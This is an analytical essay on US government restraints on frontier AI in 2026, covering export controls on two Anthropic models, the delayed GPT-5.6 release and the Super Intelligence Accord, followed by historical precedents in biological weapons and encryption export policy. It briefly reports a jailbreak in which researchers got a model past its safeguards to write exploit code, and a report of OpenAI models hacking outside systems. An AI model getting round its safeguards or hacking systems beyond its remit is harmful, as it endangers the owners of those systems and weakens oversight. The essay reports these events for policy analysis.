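On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train one.

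The letter did not explain the danger, as Anthropic complained that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with White House officials soon afterwards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

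The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks said that it could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or pull the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports this account alongside Anthropic's, which was that a tester had found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic also warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies could release almost no new models.

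Anthropic later tested the claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, cutting off foreigners did not deny China any new capability.

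The tests were Anthropic's own, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. Officials could also answer that they were worried about what the next jailbreak would reveal. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so anyone who got through all of Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos. That worry is reasonable, but it applied just as much on June 9. Government testers had by then spent weeks trying to break the safeguards, and the government did not stop the release.

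To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Diversion is the export-control term for goods reaching people who aren't supposed to have them. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

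Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators early access to any model that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, to tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside compute for government testing. The June order had invited companies to do much of this voluntarily. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and might have agreed anyway, but it made these promises just after the government had shown what it could do to a company that refused a request.

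### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs a license to export something. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This letter relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but covered foreigners from all countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice odd and notes that the letter named no military-intelligence use enabled by the models.

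Whether anything was exported is a harder question. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 send questions and get answers, without ever receiving its weights or code. The Commerce Department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

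Its best reply would be that foreign laboratories can distill any model they can query. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This is a good argument, but the comparison isn't exact, because distillation seems much more practical than reconstructing source code.

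Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks the weights are plainly a technology the government can control, and that some answers might be as well, such as instructions for building hacking tools. But a control on the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards, and a control on dangerous answers would not obviously justify banning all other answers. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered such use.

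Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. The Commerce Department withdrew its controls a week later, which left the order's legality unresolved. The doubtful legal basis did not delay the order's effect, since Anthropic had complied the evening it was issued.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, then asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

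OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

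The public got the model on July 9, thirteen days late, after OpenAI said that government leaders had given it a green light. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told CNBC he had had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A week later, CNBC learned that the administration had begun deciding which organizations would get early access to future models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

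### Licensing in practice

Several commentators concluded that the United States now had a licensing system, despite what Trump had written in June. An analyst at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and claimed vindication in the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 release.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the fullest version of the argument. In August, Conner wrote that the administration was deciding what standards a model must meet, who could get it early and when the public could. Conner argued that these steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did, and that companies would treat the government's requests as orders because they had all seen what happened to Anthropic.

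That last step is hard to prove. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and it had its own reasons to want good relations with Washington. But it changed its launch plans two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline, then waited for approval. A company that has to wait for permission, and has good reason to fear going ahead without it, is in much the same position as one that needs a license, but it lacks the protections a licensing law would normally give, such as published standards, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal.

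The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked Trump to do so. Conner's second article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare in October, pointed out that the public did not know which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the British AI Security Institute's pre-release tests. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

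There is a case for keeping the questions in the NSA's test secret. If officials published them, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and hackers might learn what to look for. But these risks don't justify hiding the rules on how long a review may last or how a company can contest the result.

Conner warned that secret rules invite favoritism. An administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one, or hold up one company's model while approving a competitor's. Conner gave no evidence that either had happened. Conner proposed a law that would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic said in its protest against the June letter that it also wants the government to have a legal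 power to block unsafe releases.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, less than three weeks after Amodei's call for pacing, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

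Self-policing looked unreliable on the day the Accord was signed, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text mentions future "laws or regulations", and the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

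On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, the Washington Examiner reported. Trump chose the official who coordinates the country's spy agencies even though the Accord deals mostly with auditing and corporate boards, which a financial regulator or the Commerce Department could oversee.

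The task force began setting deadlines under the Accord on December 3. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Auditors can start by examining how a laboratory works, but they can't judge whether its controls are adequate until the standards are set.

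### What the measures slowed

None of these measures was a limit on AI development. The table classifies them by what they restricted and how they might have affected the next model.

| Measure | What it restricted | Kind | Effect on building the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Who gets a covered model first | Voluntary access control | None directly |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Use by foreigners, and in practice by all customers | Compulsory access control | Possibly slight, through foreign employees |
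| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Use by the general public | Access control at the government's request | None known |
| Accord and December deadlines | Nothing yet | Neither, since they concern audits and internal controls | None so far |

The laboratories kept training while their models were unavailable. By late November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, successors to the models the government held back in June.

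The June export controls came closest to affecting development, because they applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Researchers who lose access to the best model will probably work more slowly. The waiting period Amodei proposed in November is based on the same idea. But the controls lasted less than three weeks and covered only part of the staff, and nobody in the government presented them as a way to slow research.

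Delaying a release can also slow a company indirectly. Anthropic lost sales of its newest model for 19 days and put engineers to work on a classifier. If releases were delayed by many months, a company would have less revenue to spend on training, and investors might become less willing to make up the difference. Delays of two or three weeks are too short to have these effects.

### Restraint or protection of an asset

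It is reasonable to see the beginnings of restraint in this record. Officials held back a leading American model twice in a month, at real cost to the companies, when before June it was easy to assume that fear of China would always prevent this. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order also created what a compulsory system would need most, a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The NSA now has the job of running such a test, and it could add others for dangers such as the ability to do AI research without human help.

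The details of the June controls fit the other reading better. An official worried about loss of control would have no reason to distinguish between users by nationality, because a model that escapes from an American user is as dangerous as one that escapes from a foreigner. The order in which the models returned also suggests that the government was protecting an asset. Selected American organizations got Mythos 5 back on June 26, while the public got Fable 5, which had more safeguards, only in July. The early return had a good defensive reason, since those organizations were using Mythos to repair their systems, but it shows that officials wanted to keep the dangerous capability in American hands rather than take it out of use.

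Trump's order reads the same way, with its references to "global AI dominance", protecting American technology from theft and deploying the best systems rapidly. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, treats the order and the June letter as signs of the securitization of frontier AI, in which decisions about who may use a model quietly move out of open politics. The letter is a fairly clear example of an exceptional measure, since it was secret and took a product away from millions of people in an evening.

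Some critics think the government was simply punishing Anthropic, but hostility toward the company doesn't explain why OpenAI also had to wait. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not seriously frightened by the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. Within two weeks, however, officials also asked OpenAI for a delay, even though OpenAI was in favor with the administration. Hostility may still explain why Anthropic got an order while OpenAI got a request.

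The China argument was also used against the controls. An article in War on the Rocks warned that every unpredictable pause in access to American models gives foreign customers a reason to adopt Chinese ones, and argued that the spread of AI matters at least as much to American competitiveness as the frontier does. It recommended a proper regulator, which Trump's order had ruled out, so that companies and customers could plan around rules they know. Graylin and Rosenwasser likewise argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate it better at home without stifling competition.

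Export law would in any case be a poor tool for a halt, because it governs only what leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. If a company trains a stronger model in an American data center and shows it only to American employees, there is no export for the Commerce Department to forbid. The June order covers release and expressly creates no permit requirement for development, and the Accord depends on consent. To stop a training run, the federal government would need a new law from Congress or a much bolder reading of an existing one.

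## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

The United States has stopped one of its weapons programs without waiting for its rival to do the same. On November 25, 1969, during the Cold War, President Nixon announced that the country would give up biological weapons. He had no agreement with the Soviet Union and knew very little about what Soviet laboratories were doing. Few precedents are closer to the unilateral disarmament that opponents of an AI slowdown warn against.

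### A small program with few friends

The program was then 27 years old. Secretary of War Henry Stimson proposed it to President Roosevelt in an April 1942 memo, quoted in the Department of the Army's history of the program. Stimson called biological warfare "dirty business" but thought the country had to be prepared for it. By the end of the Second World War the main site, Camp Detrick in Maryland, had some 250 buildings and about 3,500 employees, according to The New York Review of Books. The Army later renamed it Fort Detrick and built a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas.

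Army scientists worked on anthrax, tularemia (rabbit fever), Q fever and other diseases, and on wheat rust, a fungus that destroys crops. They tested some agents on volunteers. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001), a guide to the declassified papers, quotes a description of Seventh-day Adventist soldiers strapped to chairs in the Utah sun, among cages of animals, while Q fever blew over them. In mock attacks, testers dropped light bulbs full of a simulated agent in the New York subway and sprayed another from briefcases at Washington's National Airport.

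The stockpile was small and included 220 pounds of anthrax. Living agents decay, so the Army had to keep replacing them, and sixteen tons of fresh wheat rust cost $800,000 a year. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the cost of agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year, and biological research cost around $20 million. Together they came to roughly 0.03% of American defense spending.

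The armed services didn't much want the weapons either. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who toured Fort Detrick in 1963 as a government consultant, explains why in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. An air force planning a raid needs to know how many aircraft to send, and for a germ weapon that depends on how many bacteria make a person ill. The tests on volunteers had answered that question for tularemia, but as far as Meselson knows, the Air Force still didn't buy the weapon. Biological weapons also had hardly anyone to defend them outside Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff, while the B-1 bomber had subcontractors in 48 states.

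### Trouble from chemical weapons

Much of the public anger that affected the biological weapons program was about chemical weapons. In March 1968 a nerve gas test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah went wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep nearby. Other accounts put the number killed or injured above 6,000. In Vietnam, American forces were spraying herbicides and using tear gas. Many governments thought this violated the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and which the United States had never ratified. In *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in both kinds of weapon, emphasizes how television reports in early 1969 added to public concern. Officials and critics grouped the two together as "CBW", chemical and biological warfare, so a scandal about one also damaged the other.

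On April 30, 1969, Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for an immediate review of policy on chemical and biological weapons, and that review led to the end of the biological program. Laird wanted to keep chemical weapons. That summer he told his staff to stop saying "CBW" because it lumped two separate programs together, according to the State Department's document list, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

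On May 28, Kissinger (1969) told the agencies in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* to examine the threat, the possible uses of the weapons and the alternatives to current policy, including arms control. He had to extend the September deadline by a month because the Defense Department was late with its contribution.

### How the agencies decided

On October 22 Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, sent Kissinger the conclusions of the President's Science Advisory Committee. The committee recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. DuBridge agreed, and wanted to publicize such a decision widely because he thought years of inconsistent policy had made people cynical.

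The staff of the National Security Council (NSC) summarized the agencies' findings for a meeting on October 30. They described biological agents as highly toxic and fairly cheap, but unreliable and hard to control, and doubted that the United States could usefully retaliate with them. If an enemy spread a disease in American cities, two weeks might pass before people fell ill, and officials might never learn who had done it. A retaliatory germ attack would need more weeks to take effect and would probably achieve no military objective. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would make germs redundant. The staff saw an advantage in non-lethal agents only against poor countries that had no defenses and could not hit back.

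They laid out four options: to keep a full capability, to keep only incapacitating agents, to do research for both offense and defense, or to do research for defense alone. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs favored the last, which was also the only option that would allow the United States to support a British draft treaty against biological weapons. The full report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), followed on November 10.

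Nixon heard the arguments at a meeting on November 18 (minutes in Mauroni 2014, *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*). General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the weapons. He said that they cost little, that nobody could easily verify what an enemy had, and that being unable to respond would be a catastrophe. The plant at Pine Bluff could go into production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years.

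This was a familiar disarmament argument, but Wheeler himself undermined it by saying that if an enemy used biological weapons, the United States would have to reply with massive conventional or nuclear force. That left little use for American biological weapons. Laird said that they had no deterrent value and that the government should renounce them. DuBridge doubted their value for retaliation. Wheeler then conceded that the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and asked for a minimal research program directed at defense.

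Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, had prepared a briefing in which he first admitted how little his agency knew about Soviet capabilities and intentions. Nobody at the meeting proposed delaying the decision until the agency knew more. Michael Kuiken argued in 2025 that Americans should always assume China's best AI is hidden. Nixon's advisers could have assumed the same about Soviet biological weapons and still reached their decision, because American biological weapons would have been no help against them.

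### The announcement and the toxins

A week later, in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) renounced all biological weapons, both lethal and incapacitating. He asked the Defense Department how to dispose of the stocks, supported the British draft and promised to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. The United States kept its chemical weapons but pledged not to use them first.

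Kissinger set out the details in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). He dropped the term "CBW", as Laird had wanted, and renamed the biological side "The Biological Research Program". He limited that program to defense, but allowed research into offensive techniques that the country needed to understand to defend itself.

The decision left the status of toxins unsettled. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, but chemists might also make them, so officials disagreed about whether they were biological or chemical weapons. The American stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of producing toxins by either method. Laird's Defense Department wanted to give up toxins made from organisms but keep studying how to make them chemically, which it could not yet do. The State Department wanted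 to renounce all toxins.

Meselson wrote a paper for Kissinger called "What Policy for Toxins?", which the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates to January 1970. In it he borrowed a line from a Washington Post editorial asking how a president could "renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism". In February Nixon renounced all toxin weapons, however they were made. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that only the passage about the president's credibility had mattered.

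The only source for this is Meselson's memory, but it fits the minutes of November 18, in which Nixon called the public relations aspect "very important". Meselson had also been giving Kissinger, a friend from Harvard, papers on the subject. He gave him a copy of Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain* too, a novel about a deadly organism from space, and Kissinger passed it on to the president. But by November nearly every agency had reached the same conclusion, so Meselson's influence on the main decision is harder to separate from everyone else's.

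### Closing the laboratories

*Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* reported in 1970 that the Joint Chiefs and the Army still wanted to keep Fort Detrick at half capacity. Robert Finch, the secretary of health, education and welfare, wanted its laboratories for his own department. Guhin thought the government could announce that Pine Bluff would take no part in any military program after the weapons were gone, and that it would not be mothballed for future use.

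Fort Detrick's conversion became public on October 18, 1971 (Richard Nixon Presidential Library, *Resources for Chemical & Biological Warfare*, 2023). Much of the site became a center for cancer research (Byron, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2012), though the Army kept some defensive work there. The Army destroyed most of the biological weapons in 1971 and 1972.

This was literal desecuritization, because civilian scientists took over an army's laboratories. It also made the decision hard to reverse. The B-1 kept flying after its cancellation, but a president who wanted germ weapons back would have had to rebuild a plant and recruit a staff. Nixon had also told the NSC that the government would still get all the information it needed if the work moved to the health department, and that the move "relaxes the scientists".

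The destruction was incomplete. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a secret store of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in apparent violation of Nixon's orders.

### Which reasons counted

The declassified papers best support two explanations: officials saw little military use for biological weapons, and they had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Laird's wish to protect the chemical arsenal also mattered. By Mauroni's account, the renunciation did not protect it, because Congress continued to treat chemical and biological weapons together and the modernization of chemical weapons suffered.

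Nixon gave the public a different reason, that germs might cause global epidemics. In *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on the American program, Tucker calls this a red herring, since none of the agents in the arsenal spread from person to person. Nixon also hoped for political credit and, according to Wampler, had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved such things.

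Meselson also objected to biological weapons because they were cheap. When he toured Fort Detrick in 1963, a colonel told him that the Army made anthrax because it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that a cheap strategic weapon was the last thing the United States should want, since only rich countries could afford the existing ones. In 1966 he pointed out that nobody could afford to build a nuclear bomb in a workshop, but that this might not be true of germ weapons, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (1966).

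Tucker finds it plausible that American planners shared this fear of a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale. In his view, Nixon gave up the weapons partly to mislead other countries into thinking they weren't worth having. The argument is good, but nobody mentions it in the minutes of November 18, so it may have influenced Nixon less than it persuaded later writers. The trials also don't contradict the NSC staff, because a weapon can kill many people and still be of little use to a general who can't predict whom it will kill or when.

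Nathan Sears counted the later treaty among the few cases in which treating a danger as a threat to all humanity succeeded. Nixon warned publicly that humanity already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction", but in private he and his advisers mostly discussed deterrence, Congress and the press. On the American side, at least, the success owed more to national interest than Sears's account implies.

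### The Convention and the Soviet program

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972, and it took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons or toxins for hostile purposes. The Convention provides for no inspections, but a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials had little reason to insist on stronger enforcement, since they had already decided to disarm whatever the Soviets did.

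The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons program. In the early 1970s it set up a network of nominally civilian institutes, later known as Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Meselson, who at first found that explanation plausible, led the team that disproved it in the 1990s. The West learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

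Soviet leaders may have expanded their program because they didn't believe the Americans had stopped. Wampler lists several reasons for suspicion. A retired American general had boasted in 1964 that spreading brucellosis over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe, and Nixon's allowance for research into offensive techniques made it hard to tell defense from offense. Wampler thinks the revelations about the CIA also contributed, but they came out in 1975, after the expansion had begun, so they can't explain the decision to expand. Soviet leaders may simply have seen a chance to be the only great power with such weapons.

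In the 1990s, governments negotiated an inspection protocol to repair the Convention. It would have required declarations, random visits to declared sites and short-notice investigations of suspicious ones. The George W. Bush administration found 37 serious problems with the draft and rejected it in 2001, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* explains. Officials said it would fail to catch violators, create a false sense of security and burden American drug companies. The last objection may have been exaggerated. After the talks had collapsed, Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, told Meselson that the industry would welcome verification because its valuable secrets lay in research laboratories, not factories.

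### Whether Soviet cheating made it a mistake

Nixon said he hoped the American example would contribute to peace and understanding. If he meant to persuade the Soviet Union to follow it, he failed, because the Soviets went on to build the largest biological weapons program in history. This is discouraging for anyone who expects a rival to reciprocate unilateral restraint.

The United States would not necessarily have been safer with biological weapons of its own. Soviet biological weapons could have killed a great many Americans, but so could Soviet missiles, and the United States relied on its nuclear weapons to deter both. An American biological program might well have given the Soviets a reason to spend more on theirs, and it probably would not have made them stop, since they were willing to break a treaty to continue.

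Nuclear deterrence is weak against a secret biological attack, because a president can't retaliate against an attacker whom nobody can identify. The NSC staff recognized this in 1969 and concluded that the country could do little about such an attack except improve public health and perhaps build better warning devices. An American biological arsenal would not have helped. Spending on defense and intelligence might have, but the government spent too little on at least one of them. Laird planned to halve the biological research budget to about $10 million a year, although some of the savings came from ending offensive work. Giving up the weapons made it more important to monitor rivals, but a government review in early 1971 found that intelligence on Soviet and Chinese biological programs was inadequate.

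The renunciation may also have discouraged poorer countries from developing germ weapons, even though the Soviet Union cheated. If the richest country in the world had kept developing these cheap weapons, poorer countries would have had an example to copy and an excuse. Iraq and South Africa built programs anyway. When Statecraft asked Meselson whether more countries would have biological weapons without the Convention, he called it "a very difficult question to answer".

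Meselson still thinks a treaty without inspections is worth having, for a reason he learned from a Soviet negotiator. When a government committee considers building a forbidden weapon, somebody from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out. The risk of exposure didn't stop the Soviet program, but it could still matter to a government that wants the weapon less or fears embarrassment more.

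On balance, the renunciation served American interests even though the Soviets cheated. The United States gave up a weapon that it did not expect to use and could not use well. In return, it got a treaty and a stronger position from which to object when other countries armed. The benefit for limiting proliferation is uncertain, but the United States lost so little that even a modest benefit would have justified the decision.

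### What the precedent offers AI

Renouncing biological weapons was easy in 1969 because American officials expected to lose little by it. The only senior official who defended the weapons gave way before the meeting was over. Officials who see frontier AI as a race would expect to lose far more by holding back.

It is disputed whether a country without superintelligence would have another deterrent. Hunter Ash's argument implies that it would not, while James Fearon's implies that its nuclear weapons might still serve. Statecraft's interviewer asked Meselson what people worried about AI could learn from chemical and biological deterrence. He replied that deterrence had never been his subject, and that he had argued against having the weapons in the first place.

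A commenter on *Lessons for AI Governance from the Biological Weapons*, a post that applies the Convention's history to AI, takes some encouragement from it. The commenter cites the American rejection of inspections in 2001 as evidence that governments act on their leaders' idea of the national interest, which can change. The 1969 decision also supports this, and in that case the change favored restraint. American officials dismissed biological weapons within a few years of the trials that had shown how deadly they were, so the reason was not that the technology had failed. But those officials had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and today's agencies would need a comparable reason to feel safe without the most capable AI.

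## Encryption, atomic energy and satellites: technologies released from security control

The United States gave up biological weapons before civilian scientists took over the laboratories. Governments have more often released a technology from security control because people wanted to use it. Encryption is the example closest to AI, since it is also software that American companies wanted to sell everywhere and intelligence agencies wanted to keep from foreigners.

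### Why encryption counted as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did most of the work on encryption in the United States, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Then IBM developed a cipher that the government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages over a line that others can monitor.

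Whitfield Diffie, one of those academics, later joined Susan Landau in writing a history of the dispute, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules. They recount that the government first sought the kind of control over research that it claimed in atomic energy, where an idea can be secret from the moment somebody has it. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal restraints, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers.

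Export law served the NSA better. The State Department kept encryption on the Munitions List, which also covers tanks and missiles, and took the NSA's advice on licenses. The alternative was the Commerce Department's list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to the National Research Council, the choice of list mattered so much because the State Department could take as long as it liked over a munitions license and refuse it on any ground of national interest. It didn't have to consider whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere, and courts could not review its decisions. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days, have specific grounds for a refusal and consider foreign supply, and courts could review its decisions.

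The security case for strict control was serious. Armies had always used codes, and a State Department official told the courts that the spread of encryption would help foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers hide information that the United States needed. The National Research Council found that senior intelligence officials wanted to delay this spread, though they did not expect to prevent it forever. They also wanted to use license applications to learn how new products worked.

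No law restricted encryption inside the United States, but export controls weakened it there too. Diffie and Landau point out that the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for the home market would have cost more and shown foreign customers that theirs was weaker, so companies often sold the weak version to everyone. Controls aimed at foreigners therefore limited what Americans could buy, although they did not stop anyone from inventing better ciphers.

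### The 40-bit limit and the Clipper chip

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, that products with keys of no more than 40 bits would get quick approval for export. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all.

There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second, so trying every key would have taken about 15 days. DES has 56-bit keys, which are 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as numerous. The same computer would have needed about 2,750 years to try them all.

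The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. The limit suited neither companies nor the NSA. A 40-bit key was too weak to protect company plans that had to stay secret for years. The NSA had to decide in a fraction of a second whether an intercepted message was worth recording, and even weak encryption would frustrate that if enough people used it.

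The Clinton administration tried another compromise on April 16, 1993. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) introduced the Clipper chip, which government engineers had designed to scramble telephone calls. Two separate organizations would each hold one of a device's two numerical keys in "escrow", and police officers with a court order could obtain both and listen in. The program was voluntary, but when asked whether it would restrict stronger encryption if Clipper failed, the administration said that was a question for a later review and that Americans had no automatic right to an unbreakable commercial product.

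In February 1994 the White House announced that companies could export products containing the Clipper chip to most countries (White House, 1994). Few people wanted them. Industry and civil liberties groups opposed the scheme, and foreign buyers had reason to avoid telephones whose encryption keys the US government held.

### A change of department

Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council to study the whole policy. The council's sixteen-member panel included many former officials, and thirteen members had security clearances. In 1996 the council concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, although critics of the government had expected the panel to take the government's side. It recommended letting companies export DES products freely if they gave the government the technical details. It also recommended keeping some controls to "buy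 time" for the security agencies to adjust.

The panel was less sure than many critics that foreign companies had already made the controls pointless. One American firm had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, and anyone could download good encryption software from the Internet. However, a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign-made general-purpose programs with built-in encryption. Determined foreign users could get encryption, but ordinary users mostly used whatever encryption came with American software. The panel concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption, and that keeping them would eventually create foreign competitors.

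On November 15, 1996, President Clinton moved all nonmilitary encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) cited growing civilian use and the value of the market, and said Commerce Department controls could protect national security well enough.

Clinton removed much of what made the Commerce Department's list lenient, so moving encryption there was less of a desecuritization than it looked. *Executive Order 13026* (1996) set aside the rules on foreign supply, on the ground that exports could do harm even if buyers could find comparable products abroad. The Defense and Justice Departments gained the right to review every license application. Clinton also provided for returning encryption to the Munitions List if a future export law proved too weak. Some of the State Department officials who had handled applications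 moved to Commerce and continued the same work. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for escrow.

### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley and asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. The department said he needed one for the program, for his academic paper and for instructions written in English. It dropped the requirement for the paper only in June 1995, after Bernstein had sued. Under the rules, posting code on a website that foreigners could open counted as an export, while printing the same code in a book did not. MIT Press had already printed the code of PGP, a popular email encryption program, in a typeface that computers could read easily, and the government did nothing about it.

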